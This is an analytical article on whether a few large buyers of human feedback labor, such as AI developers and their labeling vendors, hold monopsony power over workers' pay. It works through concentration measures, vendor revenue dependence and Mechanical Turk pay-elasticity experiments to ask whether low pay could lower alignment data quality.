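# Buyer power in human feedback labor markets and its effect on alignment data quality

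## Human feedback, the people who supply it and the meaning of buyer power

Human feedback means the judgments, rankings, corrections, grading criteria and attack attempts that people produce to train or test AI models. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy this work in bulk, mostly through vendors that recruit and manage the workers and sell their output. A few developers buy much of it, which may give them or their vendors what economists call monopsony power, a buyer's ability to pay less than a competitive market would without losing all its workers. Such power could lower feedback workers' pay, and poorly paid workers may judge with less care. Because models learn from those judgments, pay can affect alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend.

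### From a worker's choice to a model's behavior

The basic product is the preference label, a record of which of two model answers a person judged better. Workers also write answers that a model learns to imitate, and they draw up grading criteria that list what a good answer to a given question must contain. A person or another model then scores answers against these criteria. Safety labels mark an answer as, for example, violent or demeaning to a protected group. In red-teaming, workers look for a model's faults by trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden output.

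Workers can do several of these jobs in one sitting. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, they saw four to nine answers to the same prompt, scored each from one to seven, answered a set of safety questions about each, and then ranked them all. This account comes from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies have published about six model families. In Anthropic's early procedure, the worker typed a message, the model produced two replies, and the worker chose one to continue the conversation. In the red-teaming version, the worker tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

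Developers break a ranking into pairs, so nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons, minus any ties. They use these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The usual method models the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the workers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model then stands in for the workers by scoring new answers from the language model, and a learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A worker's choice, mistaken or not, affects the language model only through the reward model's scores, which change its behavior even on prompts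 the worker never saw.

### Who hires whom, and what developers disclose

One or more intermediaries stand between the developer and the worker. The developer decides what to collect, writes the guidelines and sets the budget. The vendor decides whom to recruit and test and, if it contracts with the workers directly, what to pay them. A subcontractor or online platform decides who may join, which tasks each person can see and what a buyer may do with work it rejects. The worker decides which tasks to take and how much care to give them.

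The chain can be shorter or longer than this. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where "requesters" have posted small tasks since 2005, a developer can deal with workers directly and set their pay. But the company Crowdflower used to post tasks there for other firms, as Kingsley, Gray and Suri note in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* (2015). The length matters because the final buyer may not be the firm that sets the pay. If a developer pushes its vendor for a lower price, the vendor may pay workers less or accept a smaller margin.

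Developers once described their workers in some detail. OpenAI reported using about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, whom it found through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Over half lived in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States, and nine in ten had a degree. Anthropic's early work relied on US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "master" qualification, and later on workers from Upwork. The company did not screen them by how well they agreed with one another. Developers later disclosed less. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention "several data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers. Chalkidis found no further information on hiring for OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and little for Google's Gemini beyond a reference to the company's own best practices. Chalkidis did not look for pay rates. The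 developers' technical reports are not enough to establish who buys feedback, through whom and at what price.

### What monopsony means

The word "monopsony", which dates from Joan Robinson's *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933), misleadingly suggests a single buyer. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, define a firm's monopsony power by its supply elasticity, written *e* here, which is the percentage change in the labor it can obtain when it changes its pay by one percent. If *e* is 2, a buyer that cuts pay by 10 percent loses 20 percent of its workers. Under perfect competition it would lose them all. By this definition, a buyer with many rivals can still have monopsony power, and a very large buyer can have little if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes.

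Economists trace a low elasticity to three sources, one of which is a small number of buyers. A large buyer knows that its own hiring pushes up the going rate, so it hires fewer workers. In the simplest model in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu 2024), the elasticity facing a buyer equals the elasticity of the whole market divided by the buyer's share of employment. If the market's elasticity is 1, a buyer with a quarter of employment faces an *e* of 4. But this result depends on how buyers compete. If jobs are identical and buyers compete by outbidding each other, two buyers are enough to raise pay to the full value of the work, since either could take every worker by offering a cent more.

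Buyer power also comes from the difficulty of finding tasks. Workers choose among the jobs they know about, so a better-paid task that nobody finds doesn't push other requesters to raise their pay. In 2014, Kingsley and colleagues posted a task on Mechanical Turk that asked workers how they had found it. Almost half of the 4,856 responses came from workers who had found it through online forums outside the site. The researchers took this as a sign of how much searching requesters leave to workers.

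Differences between jobs also give buyers power. A person who enjoys judging poetry, or who can only work at midnight, will accept a pay cut that would make others leave. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, considered this the most compelling explanation for buyer power on Mechanical Turk, given how many requesters the site has. Their coauthor Suresh Naidu, however, said in a Good Authority interview, *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren’t* (2018), that all three sources of buyer power were present.

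Moving work online does not automatically give buyers power either. Stanton and Thomas studied online platforms for short-term remote jobs, where job seekers far outnumber jobs, and found that workers still kept a substantial share of the gains. Employers on such platforms must also spend time and effort searching, and workers differ enough that they do not simply undercut one another.

### The basic formula

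Suppose a buyer pays everyone the same hourly rate. To obtain one more hour of work it must pay for that hour and also raise the rate a little for all the hours it already buys. The raise adds the rate divided by *e*, so the extra hour costs the rate times (1 + 1/*e*). A buyer that maximizes profit goes on hiring until this cost equals the value of what the extra hour produces. Rearranged, that gives

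pay = value of output × *e*/(1 + *e*).

If an hour of labeling is worth $25 to the buyer, the worker receives 80 percent of that, or $20, when *e* is 4, and 12 percent, or about $3, when *e* is 0.14. Dube and colleagues estimated the 0.14 figure by averaging over experiments on Mechanical Turk. It describes small tasks on one website in the 2010s, so it may not hold for physicians or programmers who grade model answers today.

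The markdown is the gap between the value of a worker's output and the worker's pay, and researchers scale it differently. Azar and Marinescu divide the gap by the pay, so when *e* is 4 their markdown is 25 percent, although the worker loses 20 percent of the value. They report that markdowns typically run from 15 to 50 percent, which means workers receive between 87 and 67 percent of the value they produce.

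The formula assumes that only the supply of labor restrains the buyer. Caldwell and colleagues therefore distinguish having power from using it. A minimum wage may force a firm to pay workers the full value of their work, but the firm still has the power and would use it again if the law were repealed. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) cites union contracts and fairness norms as further restraints.

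The assumption that the buyer cares only about hours is harder to defend for feedback work. If workers put in less effort when pay falls, a buyer that can see the results has a reason to pay more than the formula gives. In the model of Caldwell and colleagues, this effect can reduce the distortion or worsen it. The worry about bad data therefore depends on a further assumption, either that buyers cannot see quality well or that whoever sets the pay does not bear the cost of poor labels, as might be true of a vendor that sells by the label. A buyer that could see quality fully would accept worse labels only if it saved more on pay than it lost on data.

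### Where the claim comes from

The argument that buyer power lowers the quality of work predates chatbots. Researchers had noticed that higher pay on Mechanical Turk did not seem to bring better work, and some concluded that the site attracted bad workers. In 2014 Kingsley, Gray and Suri proposed a different hypothesis in *Monopsony and the Crowd*, that the market was "imperfect by design" and its frictions gave requesters some monopsony power and led to bad matches between people and tasks, which hurt both sides. Their subtitle, "Labor for Lemons?", echoes the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer an average price and the owners of good cars withdraw. In crowdwork, the parallel would be a flat rate that leads careful workers to leave or stop being careful.

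Their 2015 article describes the mechanism. Requesters can see a worker's approval rating, but workers cannot see a requester's record of rejecting work or paying for it. A requester may refuse payment without giving a reason, and sometimes keeps the work. A small fraction of requesters posts most of the tasks, so newcomers have less variety to choose from when looking for suitable work. Requesters also set one rate in advance for everyone, so they cannot offer good workers more. As a result, good workers and good requesters have trouble finding each other, which lowers the quality of the work.

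The article's 317 survey responses and 48 interviews are good evidence of what workers know and how they search. Kingsley and colleagues rely on theory to link power to quality, because they had no comparable platform without these imbalances to compare with Mechanical Turk. They also concede that they cannot show requesters paying less than the work was worth. Suri explained the puzzle about pay and quality in a 2017 talk, recorded in the notes that make up EAAMO's *Online Labor Markets II* (2017), by saying that different people get the same pay for the same work and so have no incentive to do it better. His explanation concerns the form of pay rather than its level, so the same problem would arise in a fully competitive market if requesters all posted one flat rate.

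In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argued that companies treat ordinary internet users' data as capital the companies have gathered for themselves, which weakens users' incentives to contribute and benefits the dominant "data monopsonists". In a Brookings Institution commentary, also titled *Should we treat data as labor?*, they explained that a monopsonist keeps the price of data low and buys less of it, just as a monopolist keeps its price high and sells less, so too little data is produced. Quality suffers for a different reason: incentives lead workers to work harder and produce better goods, but an economy that treats data as free doesn't provide those incentives.

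The claim about quantity is ordinary monopsony theory. The claim about quality does not follow from monopsony, because it depends on pay that rewards good work. It also rests on a comparison between pay and no pay. Feedback workers are already paid, so the argument has to show that higher pay yields better data than lower pay, which is harder. Even the claim about quantity has a rival. *Too Much Data*, an article in *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, derives low prices from a different mechanism, in which one user's data reveal information about others, who then have less reason to protect their own, so people share too much. That mechanism requires personal data that reveal information about other people. A paid ranking of two answers reveals little about other workers, so monopsony theory seems to fit feedback better.

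### The claim as a chain of links

The claim is that concentration gives buyers the power to set wages, this power affects pay and conditions, pay and conditions affect who does the work and how much effort they make, selection and effort affect label errors, and label errors affect model behavior. Each of these five links can fail separately.

1. Concentration gives buyers power over pay. It may not, if the workers can easily turn to tutoring, programming or some other job.
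2. Buyers use the power to lower pay or worsen conditions. Law, norms or the fear of losing good workers may hold them back.
3. Worse pay and conditions make workers less careful, or drive the better ones away. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who weighs payment against effort, where each further gain in quality costs more effort than the last. In such a model pay buys care only if it depends on the labels. Some tasks, moreover, hardly respond to effort: Suri's example was reading handwriting, as against hunting for typos.
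4. Less care and weaker workers put more errors into the data that the developer keeps. Checks may catch them, such as gold questions, which are tasks with a known answer mixed in with the rest. Developers also discard doubtful labels; Anthropic's early work dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.
5. The errors change how the model behaves. Random errors, which lean in no particular direction, can average out over enough data, while systematic ones, which lean the same way across workers, do not. Developers also rely increasingly on judgments that other models generate, and this dilutes the human share.

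If each link has an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance. But the later links can hold without the first two. Feedback pay may be low simply because many people are willing to do the work and have few other options, and low pay could still lead to careless labels. In that case, more competition among buyers would do little to improve the data.

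## How to measure concentration among buyers

To judge whether a few buyers have power over feedback workers' pay, a researcher first needs to know how concentrated the buying is. Measured concentration can range from extreme to almost none, depending on how the market is defined.

### Drawing the boundaries

A labor market contains the jobs that workers treat as close substitutes. Economists test a proposed market by imagining that one buyer controls all of it and cuts pay by a small amount, usually 5 percent. Suppose the buyer pays $20 for an hour of rating that is worth $25 to it. A cut to $19 raises its gain per hour from $5 to $6, so the cut is profitable if the buyer keeps more than five sixths of the hours. If it would keep fewer, the proposed market is too narrow, so the analyst adds the jobs that workers would leave for and repeats the test.

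On this test, feedback work probably isn't one market. *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), a report for the investment firm Contrary, contrasts the domain experts whom AI developers now seek with the high-volume labeling of older platforms such as Appen, which in Kim's view lack expertise. Experts can mostly do general raters' work, but not the reverse. Few general raters can grade a differential diagnosis, so they would not replace physicians who left over a pay cut for medical grading. Language divides the work further, since only someone who reads Tamil well can compare two answers in Tamil. Red-teaming may also be a separate market, because many people who would rank answers for a living don't want to spend their days provoking violent or abusive ones.

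Although the work is remote, a rater's location limits which buyers they can work for. A rater in Nairobi can work for a vendor in San Francisco only if that vendor accepts people in Kenya and has tasks for them. The relevant market therefore consists of the buyers open to workers in a given country, wherever those buyers are based.

Developers buy from vendors in one market, and vendors buy labor from workers in another. Concentration needs to be measured separately in each. The natural unit in the first market is each developer's spending with vendors. In the second, it is hours of work or, if hours aren't available, payments to workers. A vendor's revenue is a poor substitute for either because it also covers the vendor's margin and other costs. Appen (2026) reported revenue of $119.9 million for the first half of 2026, but spent about $76 million on its crowd and project employees. A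 developer that hires raters directly also counts as a buyer in the second market.

One of the two measures can be high while the other is low. If four developers buy all the feedback labor and divide their purchases evenly among twenty vendors, workers have twenty firms to choose from, but all twenty depend on the same four developers for revenue.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of the buyers' percentage shares. If four developers bought 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the feedback, the squares would be 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index would be 3,000. A single buyer would give the maximum of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized buyers that would produce the same index, which is about 3.3 in this example.

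Squaring the shares gives the largest buyers most of the weight in the score. The biggest of the four contributes more than half of the total, while splitting the smallest into ten firms would lower the score by only 90 points. When data are poor, an analyst who knows the few largest shares well can therefore guess at the rest with little effect on the score.

The example market would count as highly concentrated in the United States, where the threshold is 1,800. A market of equal-sized firms exceeds that threshold with five firms (2,000) but not with six (1,667). Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, the antitrust agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30 percent of the market. A merger of two firms with shares *a* and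 *b* adds 2*ab* to the index, so combining the example's two smallest developers would add 400. The agencies first used the 1,800 threshold in 1982, raised it in 2010 and returned to it in 2023. Officials under President Trump kept the 2023 guidelines, according to the law firm Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*.

The agencies use the threshold to screen mergers, and a score above it does not establish that anyone is underpaid. When shares are hard to measure, the guidelines let the agencies count significant competitors instead. This may be the more defensible method for feedback work at present.

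### Why the index can mislead

Since a buyer's elasticity falls as its share rises in the simplest model of Azar and Marinescu, the index can be turned into an average markdown. As a fraction of pay, and weighted by employment, it is

average markdown = (HHI / 10,000) / elasticity of the market.

With an index of 3,000, the markdown is 30 percent of pay if the market elasticity is 1 and 6 percent if it is 5. The elasticity describes how readily people leave feedback work altogether, for tutoring, translation or programming, when every buyer cuts pay at once. The index does not measure this. A programmer who grades code in the evenings and a rater with no other source of income may face the same four buyers and the same index, but it would take very different pay cuts to make each of them quit.

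The obvious correction is to include the other jobs in the market, but the index is extremely sensitive to this change. Suppose feedback makes up a fifth of all the work these people could do, and thousands of small employers offer the rest. The four developers' shares then fall to 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent, and the index drops from 3,000 to about 120, even though the workers and buyers are the same. An analyst should therefore report the index for both a narrow and a wide market, and say which jobs workers actually move to.

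The index can also understate buyers' power over pay. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, by one count, a tenth of requesters posted over 98 percent of the tasks. That extreme inequality is compatible with either low or high concentration. If 10,000 requesters were active and the top thousand were all the same size, the index would be about 10, whereas it would be close to 10,000 if one of them posted nearly everything. The 98 percent figure also ignores the length of tasks, which may take ten seconds or an hour. The very low elasticity that Dube and colleagues estimated on the site implies great power over pay at either score, since such power has sources other than concentration.

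### How much vendors depend on a few customers

Company accounts provide some figures for the market in which developers buy from vendors. Appen took 67.9 percent of its revenue from its five largest customers in the first half of 2026, down from 71.4 percent a year earlier. That share is not enough to calculate a concentration index even for Appen's own sales, because the result depends on how the revenue is divided among customers. Five equal customers would contribute about 920 points, while one very large customer and four tiny ones would contribute up to about 4,600. The US threshold falls between the two. Not all of Appen's revenue comes from human feedback work, either. The company also collects and labels data for carmakers, banks and retailers, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes 33 percent of revenue to work related to generative AI.

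Appen's loss of Google shows how dependence on one buyer can hurt a vendor. In January 2024 Google told Appen that it would end all its projects with the company by 19 March. Google had brought in $82.8 million in 2023, according to Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024). That was more than 30 percent of Appen's total of $273 million, and its shares fell by as much as 41 percent in a day, according to Business News Australia's *Appen shares slump 41 per cent after Google terminates $83m contract*.

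Appen's sales after it lost the Google contract are more informative than the fall in its share price, because a seller's weakness against a buyer depends on how hard it is to find other buyers. Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025) reports that revenue fell by 14.2 percent in 2024, to $234.3 million, mainly because of the lost contract, while adjusted revenue rose by 16 percent, to $220.9 million. If the adjustment removes Google from both years, as the figures imply, sales to Google fell by about $69 million and sales to everyone else grew by about $30 million. Appen thus replaced less than half of the lost revenue within the year, and the boom in demand for generative AI data would probably have brought some of the new sales anyway.

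Margins are weaker evidence. Appen earned a gross margin of 26 percent on Google's work in 2023, compared with 39 percent on all its work in 2024. Hard bargaining by a large customer could explain the lower margin, but so could a contract for simpler tasks.

Appen still describes it as a risk that a significant portion of its revenue comes from a few large technology companies that can shift their spending quickly, and it judged that this risk grew in 2025.

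Mercor, a San Francisco vendor that recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other experts, is now much larger. Its gross revenue, before paying its workers, was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products. These figures come from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor passed an annualized revenue rate of $2 billion in June, according to the notes to 20VC's podcast interview *Mercor CPO on Revenue Concentration from Frontier Labs* (2026).

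The 91 percent is the combined share of a category of customers, so the concentration it implies depends on how many firms are in that category. If three developers split it equally, they would contribute about 2,760 points to a concentration index of Mercor's sales, while ten would contribute about 830. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth, but confirming it would require each customer's share.

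Even a complete list of one vendor's customers would show how much that vendor depends on them, not how concentrated the market is. If ten equal developers each used a different vendor, every vendor would have one customer and a score of 10,000, but the market in which developers buy would score only 1,000. Real concentration is more plausible because the same buyers recur across vendors. Google was the largest customer loss Appen disclosed, is among Mercor's top customers, and was Scale AI's largest customer until Meta bought a stake in Scale.

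### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Sacra's investor analysis *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* estimates that Scale AI, one of the biggest vendors, had revenue of about $1.5 billion in 2024. In June 2025 Meta took a 49 percent stake in a deal that valued Scale at $29 billion, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google planned to cut its ties, and OpenAI wound down its work with Scale soon afterwards.

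Sacra gives secrecy as the motive. Vendors see developers' unreleased prompts, test sets and product plans, and one of the developers' competitors now owned almost half of this vendor. Developers could act on this worry because changing vendors costs them little. The work went back onto the market, and several vendors gained from it, including Surge and Handshake, originally a job network for students. Sacra attributes this account of how the work spread partly to Prolific, which recruits participants for research and AI training and competes in this market.

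The deal had almost no direct effect on concentration among developers buying from vendors. No developers merged, and if Google, OpenAI and Meta each kept spending what they had before, their shares stayed the same. The result changes if Meta treats Scale as an in-house department, because its spending there then leaves the open market. In the hypothetical market above, removing the 20 percent buyer would leave the other three with 50, 37.5 and 12.5 percent and raise the index from 3,000 to about 4,060, and the remaining vendors would have one fewer potential customer.

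Among vendors buying from workers, the answer depends on who picked up the work. Moving *d* percentage points of hiring from a vendor with share *a* to a vendor with share *b* changes the index by

2*d*(*b* − *a* + *d*).

If 10 percentage points of market share move from a vendor with 40 percent to one with 20 percent, the index falls by 200. If they move to one that already has 35 percent, it rises by 100. Several vendors took on the work, so the index more likely fell, but a large enough gain by Surge could have raised it. Checking this would require Surge's share of hiring before June 2025.

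The index does not account for the ownership link between Scale and Meta. Meta now owns part of Scale, so it shares in any savings on Scale's workers while also using their labels. This gives Meta more reason than an independent vendor to care about poor labels, but at least as much reason to want cheap ones.

Mercor had a similar but smaller setback when it lost Meta as a customer because of a data breach in the spring of 2026, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). All these exits are weak evidence of monopsony, because a customer's freedom to leave mainly reflects competition among sellers. The developers' power over vendors depends on how many other customers the vendors can find, and Appen's partial recovery is better evidence of that than the exits are.

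### The case against high concentration

The number of developers is growing. The Information reported that Mercor also sells to newer ones such as Reflection AI, which builds open models, and Thinking Machines Lab. A well-funded newcomer can bid for the same physicians as OpenAI, and even one more serious bidder can matter a great deal when buyers compete by outbidding each other. But it is unclear how much these two firms spend, and an entrant with 2 percent of purchases contributes only 4 points to the index.

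Vendors also sell to ordinary companies. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced a $750 million funding round in November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, and wrote that large technology companies, application makers and the Fortune 500 were adopting what Mercor had built for the leading developers. Companies have reason to emphasize diversification when they announce funding. Customers outside the foundation-model business accounted for about 9 percent of Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of the year, or about $55 million. That would be a substantial business for most vendors, but it is too small to protect Mercor much if one of its main customers left.

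Growing demand in Asia may be the stronger argument. Revenue at Appen's China division, which includes Japan and Korea, grew 80 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $76.2 million, while revenue in the rest of the company fell 27 percent, to $43.7 million. Appen attributes the growth to generative AI projects, including work for Chinese technology companies expanding abroad. Mercor intends to open an Asian office in 2027 and seek business from Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

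Whether demand from Chinese developers widens workers' choices depends on who the workers are and where they live. A Chinese developer preparing a product for Indonesia competes with American developers for Indonesian speakers, but it adds much less competition for a lawyer in Ohio who grades answers about US contracts. The new buyers may also be few, since Appen's five largest customers still provided two thirds of its revenue after the shift toward China.

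Finally, workers can register with several vendors. Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network, and Appen more than a million contractors. A person with accounts at both can take whichever task pays better, which weakens each vendor's power over workers even if the concentration index for vendors is high. But an account does not guarantee work, and a worker with four accounts and one active project in a given week has only one buyer that week. Appen's contributor satisfaction score fell from 33 to 22 in 2025, primarily because of project availability and earnings stability.

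A worker with accounts at several vendors can leave one that pays poorly. But if the vendors all sell to the same developers, switching doesn't protect the worker from a developer that lowers what it pays all of them. The market in which developers buy therefore matters even to workers who never deal with a developer.

A few developers probably account for most purchases of expert feedback in the United States. Concentration seems lower among the vendors that hire feedback workers, given the number of competing firms and the shift of work away from Scale, but the evidence is much thinner. There isn't enough data on either market to calculate a defensible concentration score.

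### The data that would settle it

The most useful document would be a table of what each developer paid each vendor, by quarter, type of work and language. Its row totals would give the concentration index for developers, and its columns would show how much vendors' customers overlap. The table would need to cover Scale, Surge, TELUS Digital and Handshake as well as Appen and Mercor, and include feedback that developers collect with their own staff.

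Measuring concentration in the second market requires data on hours worked and payments to workers at each vendor, by country and skill. Matching accounts across vendors, with names removed, would show how many people earn money from more than one vendor in the same month. That is a better test of whether workers have a choice of vendors than the number of registrations.

Neither set of records would show what other work the workers could get. To find out, researchers would have to track what people do and earn after they leave feedback work. If graders who leave quickly find tutoring or programming work that pays as much, buyer concentration may do them little harm, even at an index of 3,000. But a much lower index would still overstate graders' bargaining power if most of those who leave wait for the next project from the same few buyers.

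## How to estimate a buyer's power to set pay

How far a buyer could cut pay depends on how many workers would leave, which a count of buyers cannot show. A researcher can measure this by changing only the pay for a job and recording how much work people supply at each rate. Dube and colleagues did this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and their study is still the natural model for research on feedback work. They had reason to avoid concentration figures, noting in slides from July 2018 that a few requesters may post most of the tasks simply because they get more value from the labor than others do.

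### Measuring supply by how fast tasks disappear

Requesters on Mechanical Turk post tasks in batches, and a batch leaves the listings once workers have taken all of it. Dube and colleagues assembled records of about 645,000 batches from some 41,000 requesters, posted between January 2014 and August 2017. The records came from programs that checked the listings every few minutes. They did not show how many workers looked at a batch and passed it over, so the researchers used the time it took to fill. If workers come across a batch at a steady rate, doubling the share who accept it halves the time it stays up. The elasticity is then the percentage by which the time falls when pay rises by one percent:

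ln(time to fill) = −*e* × ln(pay) + everything else that affects the time.

The last term complicates the estimate because requesters don't set pay at random. In the raw data, batches that paid 1 percent more took about 0.19 percent longer to fill. A likelier explanation than workers avoiding higher pay is that long or tedious tasks pay more and also fill more slowly.

To remove such influences, the researchers used double machine learning. They split the batches into two halves and trained two models on one half. One model predicted a batch's pay from its other features, such as the wording of its title, the time allowed and the requester's usual rates, and the other predicted how long the batch would take to fill. They then applied both models to the other half and subtracted the predictions from the actual figures. Suppose a batch paid 20 percent more than predicted and filled 2 percent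 faster than predicted. The features don't explain either difference, so the extra pay may have caused the extra speed. The slope of the differences in fill time against the differences in pay gives the elasticity. Using the models only on batches they weren't trained on keeps overfitting from distorting this estimate.

The preferred estimate was 0.08, which means that doubling the pay shortens the time to fill by only about 6 percent. The estimate was 0.06 when the comparison was also limited to batches from the same requester. Separate estimates for three periods ranged from 0.04 to 0.17.

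The programs may have missed batches that filled between two checks, but this probably doesn't explain the low estimate. High-paying batches would be the most likely to fill that quickly, and missing them would make workers look less responsive to pay than they were. However, the estimate was lowest for 2014 to 2016, when the program checked known batches every minute, and higher for later years, when checks came every 10 or 30 minutes.

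The choice of features is a more serious problem. The features listed in the paper's appendix include the average number of a batch's tasks that workers completed per hour. Higher pay should raise that number, so subtracting everything it predicts may also subtract part of the effect of pay, which would push the estimate toward zero. The method also cannot correct for anything workers notice about a task that the listing doesn't record. Both problems are good reasons to give more weight to experiments.

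### Experiments that randomized pay

Dube and colleagues examined 18 earlier pay studies on Mechanical Turk and kept five. They rejected six because the experimenters had posted different rates one after another, so a difference in labor supply might have been due to the day or hour rather than the pay. Most of the five teams had been studying other questions, such as whether pay improves the work, and had not noticed that their data could also be used to estimate a requester's power over pay.

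Three of the experiments measured recruitment, the decision to start a task. This is hard to test on an open website, since workers who see the same task at 3 cents and at 5 cents will all take the one that pays 5 cents. The experimenters therefore posted a survey that asked workers whether they wanted to hear about future tasks. They randomly divided those who said yes into groups and used a feature of the site to show each group the new task at only one rate.

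The other two measured retention, meaning whether workers chose to continue. Workers completed a small task for fixed pay and then received an offer to do more of the same work at a randomly assigned pay rate.

| Task | Decision | Pay offered | Workers | *e* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting differences | Start | $0.50 or $1.50 | 600 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Classifying product reviews | Start | 3, 4 or 5 cents | 1,800 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
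| Listing uses for a brick | Start | 0, 5 or 25 cents | 338 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Transcribing Tagalog text | Continue | 10 to 25 cents | 328 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Marking old census sheets | Continue | 5 to 15 cents | 5,184 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The pooled recruitment estimate is 0.06, close to the observational 0.08. The researchers report a precision-weighted average of 0.14 across all five experiments. Weighting the rounded estimates by the inverse of their variance gives about 0.12, a difference too small to matter here.

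The reviews experiment is simple enough to work through by hand. Of 600 workers offered each rate, 357 accepted at 3 cents and 371 at 5 cents. The elasticity is the proportional change in acceptances divided by the proportional change in pay, both in logarithms:

*e* = ln(371/357) / ln(5/3) = 0.0385 / 0.511 ≈ 0.075.

Raising pay by two thirds, from 3 to 5 cents, attracted 14 more people. At 4 cents, 351 accepted, fewer than at 3, so chance clearly affected the results. The 95 percent range for the estimate of *e* runs from about −0.10 to 0.25. The experiment therefore cannot show that pay had any effect, but it does rule out a competitive market. If *e* had been 5, acceptances would have risen almost thirteenfold between 3 and 5 cents, and only about 29 workers would have accepted 3 cents.

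The elasticity estimates from the two retention experiments differ by more than a factor of four, which is well beyond chance. Dube and colleagues call their results remarkably consistent, which is fair if the comparison is with a competitive market. The tasks, the rates and probably the workers all changed between 2011 and 2016. An elasticity for one kind of task may be a poor guide to another, even on the same site.

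### From elasticities to pay

The basic formula given earlier, in which workers receive *e*/(1 + *e*) of what they produce, assumes a single decision by the worker. A requester who needs people both to start and to continue sets two rates. Call the value of the work *p*, the pay for starting *w*₁ and the pay for continuing *w*₂. The appendix to the paper shows that a profit-maximizing requester will choose rates such that

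(*p* − *w*₁ − *w*₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂) = ρ / (ρη₁ + η₂).

The left side is the markdown as a fraction of pay. On the right, η₁ is the recruitment elasticity and η₂/ρ is the retention elasticity. ρ is smaller when a worker finds the tasks within a batch more alike. Dividing the top and bottom by ρ makes the right side 1/(η₁ + η₂/ρ), which is one divided by the sum of the two elasticities.

Raising either rate by a cent cuts the requester's margin on each completed job by a cent, but increases the number of completed jobs in proportion to that rate's elasticity. At the most profitable rates, the loss and the gain are equal, so each rate equals its elasticity times the requester's margin. Adding the two rates gives the formula.

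The elasticities of 0.06 for recruitment and 0.14 for retention add up to 0.20, so the markdown is 1/0.20, or five times the pay. Workers then receive a sixth of what they produce, about 17 percent, which fits the paper's statement that they get less than 20 percent. The result depends heavily on the retention figure. Using the one from the census experiment would lower the workers' share to 10 percent, and using the one from the Tagalog experiment would raise it to 23 percent.

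### How far to trust the result

The 20 percent figure also assumes that requesters use all the power they have. Nobody measured what a finished task was worth to the requester. If workers received a sixth of the value, a label that cost 5 cents would be worth 30 cents to the requester, which may be right for some tasks but far too high for others.

Requesters also face little pressure to use their power fully. Suppose a label is worth 30 cents and *e* is 0.1. The most profitable rate is 2.7 cents, but a requester who pays 5 cents earns only about 3 percent less profit, because the higher rate attracts a few more workers and pay is still a small part of the label's value. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found that pay clusters at round numbers, including in online labor markets, and attributed this mainly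 to employers who don't optimize exactly. The more power employers have, the less carelessness it takes to explain the clustering. So the same low elasticity that allows requesters to pay very little also allows them to pay more, out of habit or fairness, while giving up little profit. Some research funders, such as the Russell Sage Foundation, have set minimum rates for crowd work.

Dube and colleagues looked for signs that requesters use their power. In their slides, they plot pay relative to the time allowed against the elasticity for six types of task, and they read the pattern as evidence that requesters do use it. This is suggestive at best, because there are only six points and the task types differ in many other ways.

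The experiments offered very small sums. When listing uses of a brick paid nothing, 68 of 131 workers (52 percent) accepted, compared with 69 percent at 25 cents. Many evidently accepted out of curiosity or goodwill, which would not keep someone grading chatbot answers for thirty hours a week. The workers in the recruitment experiments had also just asked to hear about more tasks, so they were probably keener than most. However, the estimate was no higher when the choice was between $0.50 and $1.50, and Dube and colleagues found little difference between low-paying and high-paying batches in the observational data. Those data exclude rewards above $5, though, so they provide little evidence about work that pays $90 an hour.

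Workers also made all of these choices within minutes. A worker who accepts a 3-cent task gives up almost nothing, because the better-paid tasks will still be there afterwards. Over several months, a low-paid worker can join another vendor or find a different kind of job. For a buyer planning a year of feedback work, the relevant elasticity is therefore probably higher than the one these experiments measured, though by an unclear amount.

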